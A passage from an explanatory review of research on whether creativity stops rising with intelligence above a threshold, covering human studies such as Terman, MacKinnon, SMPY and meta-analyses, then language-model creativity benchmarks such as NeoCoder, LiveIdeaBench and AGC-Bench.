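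Sorjonen and Melin (2019) showed a version of this problem in *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*. They simulated data on two variables. If the first is read as intelligence and the second as creativity, unintelligent people in these data could be highly creative, but very intelligent people could not be uncreative. The more low creativity scores they ruled out at high intelligence, the more often the test gave a significant necessity effect.

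*Necessary Condition Analysis* (Dul, van der Laan and colleagues, 2019) replied that this is not a false positive. The test checks only whether the variables are unrelated, and in these simulations they were related, so it was right to reject that hypothesis. The reply, which Karwowski coauthored, also states that a low p value does not prove necessity. This is a fair defense of the test, but it concedes the point that matters for creativity research, which is that a significant result can't distinguish a necessary condition from an ordinary correlation.

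Dul and colleagues had recommended two further requirements, a theoretical reason to expect necessity and an effect above zero. In practice, many researchers require an effect of at least 0.1. *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a list of criticisms and replies from ERIM, Erasmus University's management research institute, maintains that the method identifies necessity well when researchers apply all three.

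However, a straight-line relation between intelligence and creativity can also meet all three criteria. Guilford gave a theoretical reason in 1975, when he suggested that people with low IQs have less information to draw on. Shi and colleagues studied 568 children and found a correlation of 0.37 for fluency and an effect size of 0.235. By a rough calculation, if 568 people's IQs and creativity scores both followed bell curves, with no ceiling in the population, a staircase ceiling would give an average effect of about 0.1 if the two were unrelated and nearly 0.2 if their correlation were 0.37. A straight line would therefore produce most of the effect that Shi and colleagues found, and ordinary variation between samples could account for the rest.

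A better comparison would therefore keep the correlation and remove only the necessary condition. In *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis* (2025), Sorjonen and Melin propose generating about 1,000 data sets with the same sample size and correlation as the real data, then calculating the effect in each. They call the resulting interval the range of spuriousness and would accept a claim of necessity only if the real effect lies above it. Of the 25 published effects they checked, 20 lay within the range.

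Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace*, applied the same check to a study of 1,384 French workers. In that study, Mercier and Lubart had concluded that several traits, including confidence in one's own creativity, appeared necessary for creativity at work. All the necessity effects they reported were smaller than expected from the correlations alone. This is odd, because a correlation should leave a corner of the scatterplot about as empty in real data as in simulated data. The real questionnaire scores may have been distributed differently from the simulated ones, so a fair comparison should match the distribution of the scores as well as their correlation.

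This dispute reflects a disagreement about aims. According to ERIM, Ilagan and Patungan's 2018 article on intelligence and creativity criticized NCA for not specifying how the data below the ceiling arise. ERIM replies that NCA deals only with the empty space. But to judge whether that space is unusually large, a researcher has to know how large it would be without a necessary condition, and this requires some assumption about the rest of the data.

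### Impossible or only rare

A strictly necessary condition allows no exceptions. Dul writes that the outcome cannot occur without it and that nothing else can compensate for its absence. On this reading, a person below some level of intelligence cannot be highly creative, whatever their knowledge, personality or persistence. But *Chapter 2 Theory*, also from the online book, allows a looser version in which the condition is typically necessary but there may be exceptions. Guilford's "almost" fits the looser version, as does a straight ceiling line, which usually leaves a few people above it.

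A sample that contains no one with low intelligence and high creativity can't establish the strict version, because such people would often be missing even if low intelligence didn't prevent high creativity. Suppose IQ and creativity both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.25, the estimate from the largest meta-analysis. About one person in 11,500 would then have an IQ below 70 and a creativity score more than two standard deviations above the mean (roughly the top 2 percent). A sample of 1,000 would contain no such person 92 percent of the time. The 12,255 people in Karwowski and colleagues' eight studies would include only about one, while a country of 50 million would have more than 4,000.

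Dul's own account of the method supports this point. The statistics chapter explains that a necessity effect cannot exist in a population where both variables follow bell curves, because a bell curve has no upper or lower limit. Any empty corner in a sample from such a population is there because the sample is limited in size. Real tests have a highest and a lowest possible score, but these needn't be limits on what a person can do.

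Some minimum intelligence is trivially necessary, since someone who cannot understand the question "What could you do with a brick?" will not score well on a test that includes it. The more interesting claim is that a minimum exists well within the range of people who can take the test. For that to be true, the low-intelligence, high-creativity corner of the scatterplot would have to be emptier than the correlation and the shape of the scores can explain. The existing effects don't show this convincingly. Weiss and colleagues also found an even scatter in their two samples, which counts against a marked triangular pattern.

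The studies therefore indicate that highly creative people of low measured intelligence are rare. They don't show that such people are impossible, and Sorjonen and colleagues doubt that any sample could, since that would require testing everyone. In principle, one exception would disprove the strict version, but a low score on a single test may reflect illness or lack of effort. A convincing exception would be someone who scored low on several intelligence tests on different days and still did highly creative work.

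## Creative achievement among very intelligent people

Most of the evidence so far comes from short tests rather than real-life creative work. Jauk and colleagues found no breakpoint for creative achievement, but they had few participants with very high IQs. To learn whether intelligence still makes a difference at very high IQs, researchers need to follow a large group of very intelligent people for several decades.

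### Terman's children and MacKinnon's architects

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 gifted children in California, most with IQs of 140 or more. As adults they published and patented far more than the general population, but most had conventional careers, and none won a Nobel Prize. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) add in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that two future laureates, the physicists Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, took Terman's test as children and scored below his cutoff. They point out that the test was highly verbal and are confident that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both.

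No one in Terman's group won a Nobel Prize, but this is weak evidence that a very high IQ adds nothing to creative achievement. If one child in a million wins the prize, and children like those Terman studied are 100 times as likely to win it, a group of 1,500 would still produce only 0.15 laureates on average.

Terman's team also compared the 100 most successful men in the group with the 100 least successful. The two sets of men differed by only a few points in childhood IQ, but considerably in persistence and self-confidence. A very high IQ didn't guarantee success. However, Terman had chosen all of these men for their high IQs, so their IQs could not differ much.

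Donald MacKinnon and Frank Barron, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, started instead with people who were already eminent. MacKinnon studied 40 architects whom experts had nominated as exceptionally creative. Their scores on a difficult verbal intelligence test had a correlation of −0.08 with ratings of their creativity. Barron, who studied writers among others, concluded that intelligence is a negligible factor in creativity above an IQ of about 120.

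Studying only eminent people hides most of the effect of intelligence. The reason is again range restriction, this time in creativity. Suppose that IQ and creativity both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.30, and a researcher studies only the most creative 1 percent of people. Their average IQ is 112, so intelligence helped them get there, but the correlation among them is only 0.10. Someone with an ordinary IQ reaches this group only with an unusual amount of something else, such as persistence or training, while someone with a high IQ needs less of it. Within the group, differences in these other advantages therefore partly offset differences in IQ.

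MacKinnon's figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 architects. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.38 to 0.24, a range that includes the 0.10 in the example. His result is therefore not evidence that intelligence stops mattering, and neither is any other weak correlation among a few dozen famous people.

### Selecting children with a test meant for older students

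A better design is to select people for their ability in childhood, before they have achieved anything, and follow their later achievements. The psychologist Julian Stanley began such a project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later took it over and moved it to Vanderbilt University. It covers more than 5,000 people, whom the researchers plan to follow for 50 years.

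Most participants entered the study at age 12 or 13, in two steps. They first had to score in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school achievement test. They could then take the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students four or five years older, with mathematical (SAT-M) and verbal (SAT-V) parts. Nearly all of these children would score close to the maximum on a test for their own age, but their SAT scores spread out as widely as those of high school students. Few of them had formally studied algebra, so Lubinski and Benbow consider the SAT-M more a test of reasoning for them than for older students.

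The table shows the three cohorts the researchers selected by SAT scores. Doctorates include law and medical degrees, and the last row covers only participants who scored at least 700 on the SAT-M.

| Cohort | Selected in | Ability level | Average SAT-M (boys, girls) | Doctorate by age 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–1974 | Top 1 in 100 | 537, 505 | About 25% |
| 2 | 1976–1979 | Top 1 in 200 | 567, 519 | More than 30% |
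| 3 | 1980–1983 | Top 1 in 10,000 | 729, 732 | More than 50% |

Lubinski and Benbow put the rate of doctorates in the general population at about 1 percent. Comparing gifted people with everyone else doesn't test for a threshold, so the differences between the cohorts are more relevant. They estimate that the top 1 percent begins at an IQ of about 137, which puts all three cohorts above the supposed threshold, yet the share with doctorates doubles from the first cohort to the third.

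But the researchers selected these cohorts over ten years, and doctorates may have become more common during that time. A doctorate is also a qualification, not a creative product. A stronger test would compare people from the same cohort on what they made or discovered.

### The top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent

With Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow divided the participants in Cohorts 1 and 2 into quarters by SAT-M score, separately for each cohort and sex. The top quarter averaged 620 and the bottom quarter 455. More than 20 years after the test, they checked who had earned a doctorate, a high income, a patent, or tenure at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. The top quarter outperformed the bottom quarter, and Lubinski and Benbow single out the difference in tenure.

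*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports a similar comparison of more than 2,300 participants, using the sum of their mathematical and verbal scores. The outcomes include scientific and literary publications, patents, doctorates and income. The top quarter was again much more likely than the bottom quarter to reach these outcomes, although even the bottom quarter reached them at rates well above those of the general population.

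The quarters differ less in ability than the range of IQs in the top 1 percent might suggest. Lubinski and Benbow stress that this range, from about 137 to over 200, covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, but few people are near its upper end. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, half of the top 1 percent are within 4 points of its lower boundary. The bottom quarter averages about 136 and the top quarter about 147. The gap in the study is probably wider, because its researchers deliberately recruited many children from the extreme top. Still, if achievement stopped rising at an IQ of 120, the top and bottom quarters should not differ in achievement, since both are entirely above 130.

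Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies found a threshold because they could not have detected anything else. In their view, a proper study needs a test hard enough to distinguish among people in the top 1 percent, a large sample, several outcomes that few people achieve, and enough time for those achievements to develop. Terman's study allowed decades for achievements to develop, but its test measured mathematical talent poorly. Studies of divergent thinking in students meet few of these requirements.

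#### Professors, patents and degrees

A 2007 study by Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 2,409 participants for 25 years. According to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007), the group had earned 817 patents and published 93 books. Participants who were stronger in math tended to achieve more in science and technology, while those with greater verbal ability tended to achieve more in the humanities.

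Eighteen of the 2,409 people had tenure-track positions in math or science at top-50 universities. Their SAT-M scores at age 13 had averaged 697, and the lowest was 580. In the largest cohort, boys averaged 537 and girls 505, so probably more than half of the 2,409 had scored below 580. If early math scores made no difference to who got these positions, the chance that all 18 would come from the upper half would be 0.5¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000.

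Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher SAT-M scores at age 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and found this pattern in every group. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the result was similar when the researchers took the quality of the university into account. These findings are evidence against the objection that high scorers produce more patents and papers only because they get into better universities and stay there longer.

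This comparison probably understates the effect of ability. People with lower scores who earn a doctorate are likely to be unusually determined, as in the example of the most creative 1 percent, and determination also helps with research. The higher scorers still published and patented more.

It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from ability itself. The study's founders also offered services to gifted children, including summer programs in which those who scored at least 500 on one part of the SAT could complete a high school course in three weeks. Lubinski and Benbow believe such opportunities greatly help talent develop, so a child who scored 700 may have benefited from the attention the score attracted. Family background could also contribute.

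The study also has no participants of average intelligence, so it can't test the weak form of the threshold hypothesis, which says that achievement rises more steeply below an IQ of 120 than above it. It does contradict the strong form, at least for scientific and academic achievement, because achievement keeps rising among the participants, who are all far above 120.

A high SAT-M score at 13 is also not quite the same as a high IQ. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) summarize the results in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* by saying that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their pattern of abilities predicts in which field. That pattern includes spatial ability, which is the ability to picture and rotate objects in the mind. Among 160 participants with a publication or patent, the two SAT scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in the type of achievement,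 and adding a spatial test raised this to 18 percent. So some of what helps very intelligent inventors may be particular talents that a single IQ score would miss.

### More ability helps but guarantees nothing

In a 2005 letter in *Science*, 79 academics argued that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers. They explained, "Too many other factors are involved." Lubinski and Benbow reply that their data refute this. The data do show that top scores make a difference, but they also show that many other factors are involved.

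The 160 people with a publication or patent came from a group of 563, most of whom must have belonged to the top 1 in 200. By the age of 48, the other 403 (72 percent) had neither a patent nor a refereed publication in any field the researchers counted.

The proportions are not very different among people of even higher ability. Lubinski and Benbow report results for 320 people from their study and 259 from a similar program at Duke University, all of whom had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in math or verbal reasoning before age 13.

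| Achievement | Vanderbilt group | Duke group |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| At least one book | 3% | 2% |
| Neither a patent nor a publication | At least 61% | At least 52% |

The last row is calculated from the rows for publications and patents. If nobody in the Vanderbilt group had both, 24 + 15 = 39 percent would have at least one and 61 percent would have neither. If some people had both, the share with neither would be larger.

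The top quarter of the top 1 percent lies between these two groups and the 563 in ability, so probably well over half of its members, and perhaps about two thirds, have no patent or publication. Even the ablest children, then, won't necessarily become scientists or inventors. Some of those without either will have been creative in other ways, such as composing music, writing software or starting companies.

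Totals can make achievement look more widespread than it is. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that by the age of 38 the 320 people in its group had produced 392 refereed publications in science and technology, 820 software contributions and patents, and more than 1,000 achievements in the fine arts. That averages more than one scientific publication per person, but only about a quarter of the group had published in a peer-reviewed journal. One participant made 100 software contributions.

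#### Why both statements can be true

A simple model shows how creative achievement can keep rising with IQ among very intelligent people even if most of them have none. Suppose that inventiveness follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.30 with IQ, and that the most inventive 1 percent of people obtain a patent, which is about the share of American adults who hold one. The middle column gives the expected share of patent holders at each IQ if average inventiveness rises linearly with IQ. The right column assumes the same rise up to an IQ of 120 and no further rise above it.

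| IQ | Rises throughout | Stops rising at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 120 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 140 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| 160 | 12% | 2.2% |

In the straight-line model, someone with an IQ of 160 is more than five times as likely to hold a patent as someone with an IQ of 120, but 88 percent of people with an IQ of 160 still hold none. Rare achievements reveal the effect of ability well because a modest shift in the average greatly changes how many people pass a very high bar.

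Nearly everyone in the Vanderbilt and Duke groups had an estimated IQ of about 160 or more. Patents were held by 15 percent of the Vanderbilt group and 9 percent of the Duke group, which is close to the 12 percent in the middle column and well above the 2.2 percent in the right column. The comparison is rough because most of the participants were male and men hold more patents. In an earlier survey of the top 1-in-10,000 cohort, 17.8 percent of the men held a patent, compared with 4.3 percent of the women.

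The choice of career also makes a large difference. Lubinski and Benbow compared that cohort with former graduate students from leading science, math and engineering programs. By their mid-30s, 26.6 percent of the former graduate students held a patent, compared with 14.5 percent of the cohort. Among cohort members who had qualified through their math scores, the figure was 19.0 percent, which was still significantly lower. Selecting people who are already on a path to invention therefore identifies more future inventors than selecting people for an extraordinary test score at 12.

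### The correlation in ordinary samples

Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, pooled 117 correlations from 30 studies with 21,748 participants. They found an average correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.19), which means the two share less than 3 percent of their variance. Kim's 2008 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.17.

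Measurement error partly explains why the correlation between intelligence and creative achievement is weak. In studies that reported reliability, it averaged 0.75 for both measures, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.21, a little below the corrected correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. A weak correlation across the population can still mean large differences at the high end of the IQ range. In the patent example, with a correlation of 0.21, 1.8 percent of people with an IQ of 120 would hold a patent, compared with 6.4 percent of those with an IQ of 160.

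The correlation depends on the field:

| Type of achievement | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 0.19 |
| Total across fields | 0.16 |
| Arts | 0.09 |
| Everyday creativity, such as cooking or humor | 0.06 |

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that science is more intellectually demanding, and that more intelligent students are more likely to choose it as a career. If the second explanation is right, intelligence may partly influence which field people work in, not just how creative they are in it. The pattern is less certain than it looks in the table, since Kim's estimate for science was only 0.06. Still, it is a reason not to extend the results on gifted children to painters and musicians, because intelligence seems to matter most for patents and scientific papers.

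The participants were only 27 on average, and many had not had time to achieve much, which probably weakens the correlation. But measuring achievement later in life doesn't always strengthen it. In the Warsaw Study, intelligence at age 11 had a correlation of just 0.05 with creative achievement at 52. The top 1 percent of that group of 1,594 would be only about 16 people, though, so the study could easily miss a strong effect among exceptionally able children.

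Karwowski and colleagues excluded studies of gifted students and studies that measured ability by SAT scores, so their estimate is independent of the work at Vanderbilt. Like Gerwig and colleagues, they did not test for a threshold.

In 1926 Terman's colleague Catharine Cox estimated the childhood IQs of about 300 historical geniuses from their biographies. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* notes as a striking coincidence that she also found a correlation of 0.16, in her case between IQ and eminence. The agreement means little. With 300 people, the confidence interval for Cox's correlation should run from about 0.05 to 0.27, wider than the 0.12 to 0.20 that Karwowski and colleagues give for theirs. Biographers also record more about the childhoods of the most famous people, which could raise the IQs estimated for them.

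### Intelligence combined with openness

Intelligence and creative achievement are only weakly correlated, and many very able people have no creative achievements, which suggests that intelligence may need to combine with something else. In *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement*, Harris, Williamson and Carter proposed that openness to experience is one such factor. They argued that intelligence makes more difference among people who are high in openness, because someone with little curiosity or imagination is unlikely to use their intelligence for creative work.

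They tested this on 1,276 people in the United States with an average age of about 35, who took a test of fluid intelligence and completed a personality questionnaire and the Creative Achievement Questionnaire. A model of this kind has the form

log(expected achievement) = a + b × intelligence + c × openness + d × intelligence × openness

with intelligence and openness as z scores. The effect of intelligence is b + d × openness, so a positive d means that it grows with openness. Suppose b is 0.2 and d is 0.1. For someone one standard deviation above average in openness, an additional standard deviation of intelligence multiplies expected achievement by e^0.3, or 1.35. For someone one standard deviation below average, it multiplies it by e^0.1, or only 1.11.

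Harris and colleagues report full support for their hypotheses. They also distinguish two aspects of openness. They expected aesthetic openness, an interest in art and beauty, to strengthen the effect of intelligence on achievement in the arts, and intellect, an interest in ideas, to strengthen its effect on achievement in the sciences.

Despite its name, this hypothesis is almost the reverse of the original one, because it sets no IQ above which intelligence stops helping. Among very open people, Harris and colleagues expect high intelligence to separate high achievers from extremely high ones, which fits the continued gains in the Vanderbilt data. The model can also produce Guilford's triangle without a strict minimum of intelligence. People of low intelligence achieve little however open they are, while the achievements of very intelligent people range from low to high depending on their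 openness.

Weiss and colleagues object that adding conditions gives researchers more ways to find a positive result. This criticism applies less to Harris and colleagues, who had a theoretical reason to choose openness and predicted which aspect of it would go with which field.

A separate concern is that they used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the scores equals their average. Creative achievement scores are so lopsided that their variance is usually much larger than their average. Unless researchers correct for this, the results look more certain than they are, and a handful of exceptional achievers can produce a statistically significant interaction.

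Other findings on openness don't settle the matter. Shi and colleagues found that openness strengthened the link between intelligence and creativity only below their breakpoint, but they studied divergent thinking in children. A convincing test would measure achievement in a new sample of adults, and the researchers would choose the trait, the fields and the statistical model in advance.

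## Three comparisons of intelligence and creativity across language models

Comparing intelligence and creativity across language models requires choosing a measure of each. The three most direct comparisons, NeoCoder, LiveIdeaBench and AGC-Bench, use very different measures, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

### Programming problems with banned techniques

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, looked for creativity in computer programs. They took 199 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, along with 30 correct human solutions to each. To make the problems harder, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve each one and list the techniques it had used, such as loops or sorting. They then banned one of these at random and gave GPT-4 the problem again, up to five times. For one problem, the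 program had to group a list of numbers into points on a plane. After five bans, it had to do this without for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting or tuples (which store several values together).

The resulting dataset is called NeoCoder, and its score is called NeoGauge. The score of one solution is:

score = C × B × N / T

C is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. B is 1 if the program avoids every banned technique and 0 if it doesn't. T is the number of techniques in the program, and N is the number of those that none of the 30 human solutions used. NeoGauge is the average score over all problems with the same number of bans.

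Lu and colleagues work through one of GPT-4's solutions to a problem with one ban. The solution used three techniques, and only recursion (a function that calls itself) did not appear in the human solutions, so N / T is 1/3. But the solution failed the tests, broke the ban, or did both, so C × B is 0 and the score is 0. A valid solution with the same techniques would have scored 0.33.

The table gives GPT-4's results. The column for new techniques shows the average of N / T over all the model's solutions, including the invalid ones.

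| Techniques banned | Problems | Valid solutions | New techniques | NeoGauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 199 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 198 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 194 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 176 | 0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 97 | 0% | 15.3% | 0% |

GPT-4's best score was only 1.4 percent, but a score of 100 percent would require every program to be valid and to consist entirely of techniques that no human had used on that problem. Eight valid solutions out of 199, each with a third of its techniques new, would score about 1.4 percent.

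Dividing NeoGauge by the share of valid solutions gives the average share of new techniques in the valid solutions. It rises from 6 percent without bans to 17, 25 and 31 percent after one, two and three bans. The bans therefore pushed GPT-4 toward more unusual programs, but the number of valid programs fell from 32 to 16, 7 and 3. After four bans GPT-4 scored 0 because none of its programs was valid, even though its invalid programs contained more new techniques than before.

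"New" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4 chose the techniques from a fixed list of 34 labels, nearly all of them standard tools such as "for loop" and "binary search", so an original method would have to go under "misc". A program could also count as more novel for including a "pass" statement, which does nothing, if none of the 30 people had written one.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models barely show human-like creativity, but their comparison favors the human programmers. The study included only correct human solutions, so the programmers could lose points only by using a banned technique. They wrote their solutions without knowing about the bans, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they would have adapted.

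#### Methods that improve reasoning

The team also tested whether four methods for improving a model's programming would make the model more creative. Monte Carlo tree search explores many ways of continuing a program and pursues those that pass more tests. In self-correction, the model criticizes and revises its own work. In planning, it writes out the steps before the code. In sampling, it makes five attempts and the researchers keep the best.

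Lu and colleagues found that these methods did little for creativity. With three or more bans, NeoGauge was 0 with or without the methods. Without bans, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's share of valid solutions from 2.5 to 14.7 percent, but NeoGauge rose only from 0.25 to 0.54 percent. Planning raised NeoGauge to 0.50 percent, and sampling left it at 0.25 percent.

Tree search did better than this summary suggests. When Lu and colleagues tried it on CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model, the model's NeoGauge without bans rose from 0 to 0.82 percent, not far from GPT-4's 1.0. The gain almost disappeared after one ban. All these figures come from very few programs, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, sampling keeps the best of five attempts, which should hardly make a model worse, yet the number of valid solutions fell from about five to four.

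### Model size as a stand-in for intelligence

Lu and colleagues then asked whether two findings about people also hold for language models: that creative people tend to be more intelligent, and that extremely intelligent people are not necessarily extremely creative. They used a model's size as a proxy for its intelligence, measuring size by the number of parameters, which are the values set during training.

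Of the eight models compared, GPT-4 had the highest NeoGauge after almost any number of bans, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The paper tentatively concludes that larger models are generally more creative, but that an extremely large model is not necessarily extremely creative.

The second part of this conclusion is a version of the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee creativity, which is different from the threshold hypothesis. The data also show no sign of a threshold. The model that Lu and colleagues treat as the largest was also the most creative. It fell short of being "extremely" creative only in the sense that its score, like every other model's, was close to zero.

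Even the first part is uncertain because OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed the sizes of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Sonnet. Of the other five models, two have 7 billion parameters, one has 34 billion, and two, Llama 2 and Llama 3, have 70 billion. Lu and colleagues list Llama 2 among the "smaller models" that Llama 3 greatly outperformed, but since the two are the same size, the difference must come from something else, such as better training data.

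The study couldn't have revealed a threshold because most scores were near zero. If a test is too hard for all but the best models, creativity appears flat among weak models and rises among strong ones, the reverse of what the threshold hypothesis predicts.

The source for the human finding is also weak. Lu and colleagues cite a 1962 article by "Faris, Getzels and Jackson" in the *American Sociological Review* for the claim about extremely intelligent people. The article has the same title as Getzels and Jackson's book and appears to be Robert Faris's review of it, not a separate study.

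NeoCoder is now mainly of historical interest. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4 between December 2023 and April 2024, and it solved only a sixth of these easy problems even with no techniques banned.

### Scientific ideas from a single keyword

*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to the human tests of divergent thinking. In its benchmark, LiveIdeaBench, a model receives a single scientific keyword, such as "meiosis" or "food science", and has to propose a good research idea in at most 100 words. The researchers used 1,180 keywords from 22 fields. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, with 41 models from early 2025 or earlier.

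To stand for intelligence, Ruan and colleagues used LiveBench, a benchmark with tasks such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. This is a better choice than size because it measures what the models can do. Their score for creativity is the average of five scores, each from 1 to 10:

- *Originality, feasibility and clarity.* Three LLM judges, drawn at random from a panel of ten strong models, rate each idea. No model rates its own ideas.
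- *Fluency.* Another judge compares two ideas that a model gave for the same keyword. The model gets 10 points if the ideas are completely different and address different problems, and 1 point if they are academically identical.
- *Flexibility.* The researchers average the other four scores for each keyword and take the 30th percentile, which shows how well a model does on keywords that suit it less.

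"Fluency" here means how much a model's ideas differ from each other, whereas in the human studies it means the number of ideas. Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest fluency. Given the keyword "partial differential equations" twice, it proposed the same numerical method both times, and both proposals began with the same two sentences.

Ruan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.357 between models' average scores on LiveIdeaBench and their scores on LiveBench. They call this weak and conclude that general intelligence poorly predicts scientific idea generation. LiveBench scores account for about 13 percent of the variation in LiveIdeaBench averages. Still, the correlation is higher than the 0.25 that Gerwig and colleagues estimated between intelligence and divergent thinking in people.

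Ruan and colleagues' statistics for the correlation of 0.357 don't match their count of 41 models. They report a p value of 0.038 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.022 to 0.621. With 41 models, the p value would be about 0.022 and the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.60. The reported figures fit 34 models, but the supplement repeats both the figures and the count of 41. Perhaps the calculation left out seven models. Both intervals are so wide that the true correlation could be negligible or fairly strong.

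#### QwQ and o3-mini

Ruan and colleagues illustrate the weak relation with two models. QwQ-32B-preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, ranked fourth from last on LiveBench but eighth of 41 on LiveIdeaBench. OpenAI's o3-mini-high did very well on LiveBench but came 35th on LiveIdeaBench. On the scatterplot of capability and creativity, QwQ-32B-preview would be in the upper-left corner, which should be empty if capability is necessary for creativity.

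The separate scores tell a different story. The table also includes QwQ-32B, the later and much more capable version of the preview.

| Score | QwQ-32B-preview | QwQ-32B | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 6.87 | 7.77 | 7.52 |
| Fluency | 7.49 | 6.45 | 5.27 |
| Feasibility | 6.10 | 6.35 | 5.86 |
| Clarity | 7.46 | 7.98 | 7.39 |
| Flexibility | 6.71 | 6.75 | 6.17 |
| Average | 6.93 | 7.06 | 6.44 |

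o3-mini-high ranks 9th of the 41 models on originality, and QwQ-32B-preview ranks 32nd. QwQ-32B-preview still does better overall, almost entirely because it has the second-highest fluency score and o3-mini-high has the second-lowest. So o3-mini-high's ideas tend to be more original than QwQ-32B-preview's, but they resemble each other more.

Looking at originality and fluency separately also changes the comparison of the two QwQ models. Ruan and colleagues point out that the two score similarly on creativity although they differ dramatically in general capability. Their averages are close because the more capable version scores 0.90 points higher on originality but about a point lower on fluency, and these differences largely cancel out.

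Originality and fluency are nearly separate abilities in LiveIdeaBench. Across the 41 models, their published scores have a correlation of only about 0.23, compared with 0.83 among the Chinese children that Shi and colleagues tested. Fluency also varies more from model to model, with a standard deviation of 0.71 compared with 0.43 for originality, so it has more influence on the ranking. A correlation between LiveBench and originality alone could therefore be quite different from the overall correlation of 0.357.

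Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, scored higher than a newer version of similar size on originality (6.98 to 6.61), fluency, feasibility and clarity. This is better evidence than the QwQ example that a newer model need not be more creative, because it doesn't depend on fluency.

Ruan and colleagues checked their judges against six human experts, who rated 22 ideas about partial differential equations. The judges agreed well with the experts on originality. The experts did not agree with each other on feasibility, so their average was a poor standard for the judges. The check covered only one of 1,180 keywords, and the ideas were rather alike, with 20 of the 22 proposing to use machine learning to solve the equations.

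### One score from 67 datasets

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *AGC-Bench*, in July 2026. They searched the literature on AI creativity, found 497 benchmarks and got 78 of them running in a common system. Their results come from the 67 that use text, which together cover six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humor. In one task, a model has to list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. In another, it has to work out how to free a misaligned metal desk drawer with objects such as a bottle of water, scissors and an ice cube tray.

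The researchers tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on up to 50 items from each dataset. They converted each model's results to z scores and averaged them into one creativity score.

Beaty and colleagues first asked whether models have a general creative ability or are good at different things. They averaged each model's scores within each domain and applied factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between scores. A single factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance. Each of the six standardized domain scores has a variance of 1, so the factor accounts for 4.89 of a total of 6. If all the domains were equally correlated, the correlation between any two would be about 0.78, because 1 + 5 × 0.778 = 4.89.

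Beaty and colleagues call this factor *C*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in human intelligence. They compared the creativity score with several measures that might indicate intelligence. The table shows rank correlations, which depend on the order of the models on each measure but not on the distances between their scores.

| Compared with | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-string analogies (reasoning) | 82 | 0.55 |
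| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 57 | 0.62 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (general capability) | 74 | 0.77 |
| Total parameters | 42 | 0.69 |
| Active parameters | 42 | 0.37 |

The letter-string test measures reasoning without much help from memory, because it uses made-up alphabets. For example, if the alphabet begins x, k, t, m, b and "x k t" becomes "x k m", then "k t m" should become "k t b", because the last letter changes to the next one in that alphabet. The Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other tasks.

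Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity in models is related to intelligence but separable from it, emphasizing the figures of 0.55 and 0.62. Removing the part of each domain score predictable from letter-string results also made little difference, since a single factor still explained 76.8 percent of what was left.

This shows that *C* is more than the ability to solve letter-string puzzles. It is weaker evidence that *C* is distinct from general capability, because the broadest measure has the highest correlation of the five. Beaty and colleagues prefer the letter-string test because the Index mixes several abilities. But if the question is whether generally capable models are more creative, a mixture of abilities is what one wants to measure. (Another appendix to the paper puts the correlation with the Index at 0.69, which is still higher than the figures for reasoning and knowledge.)

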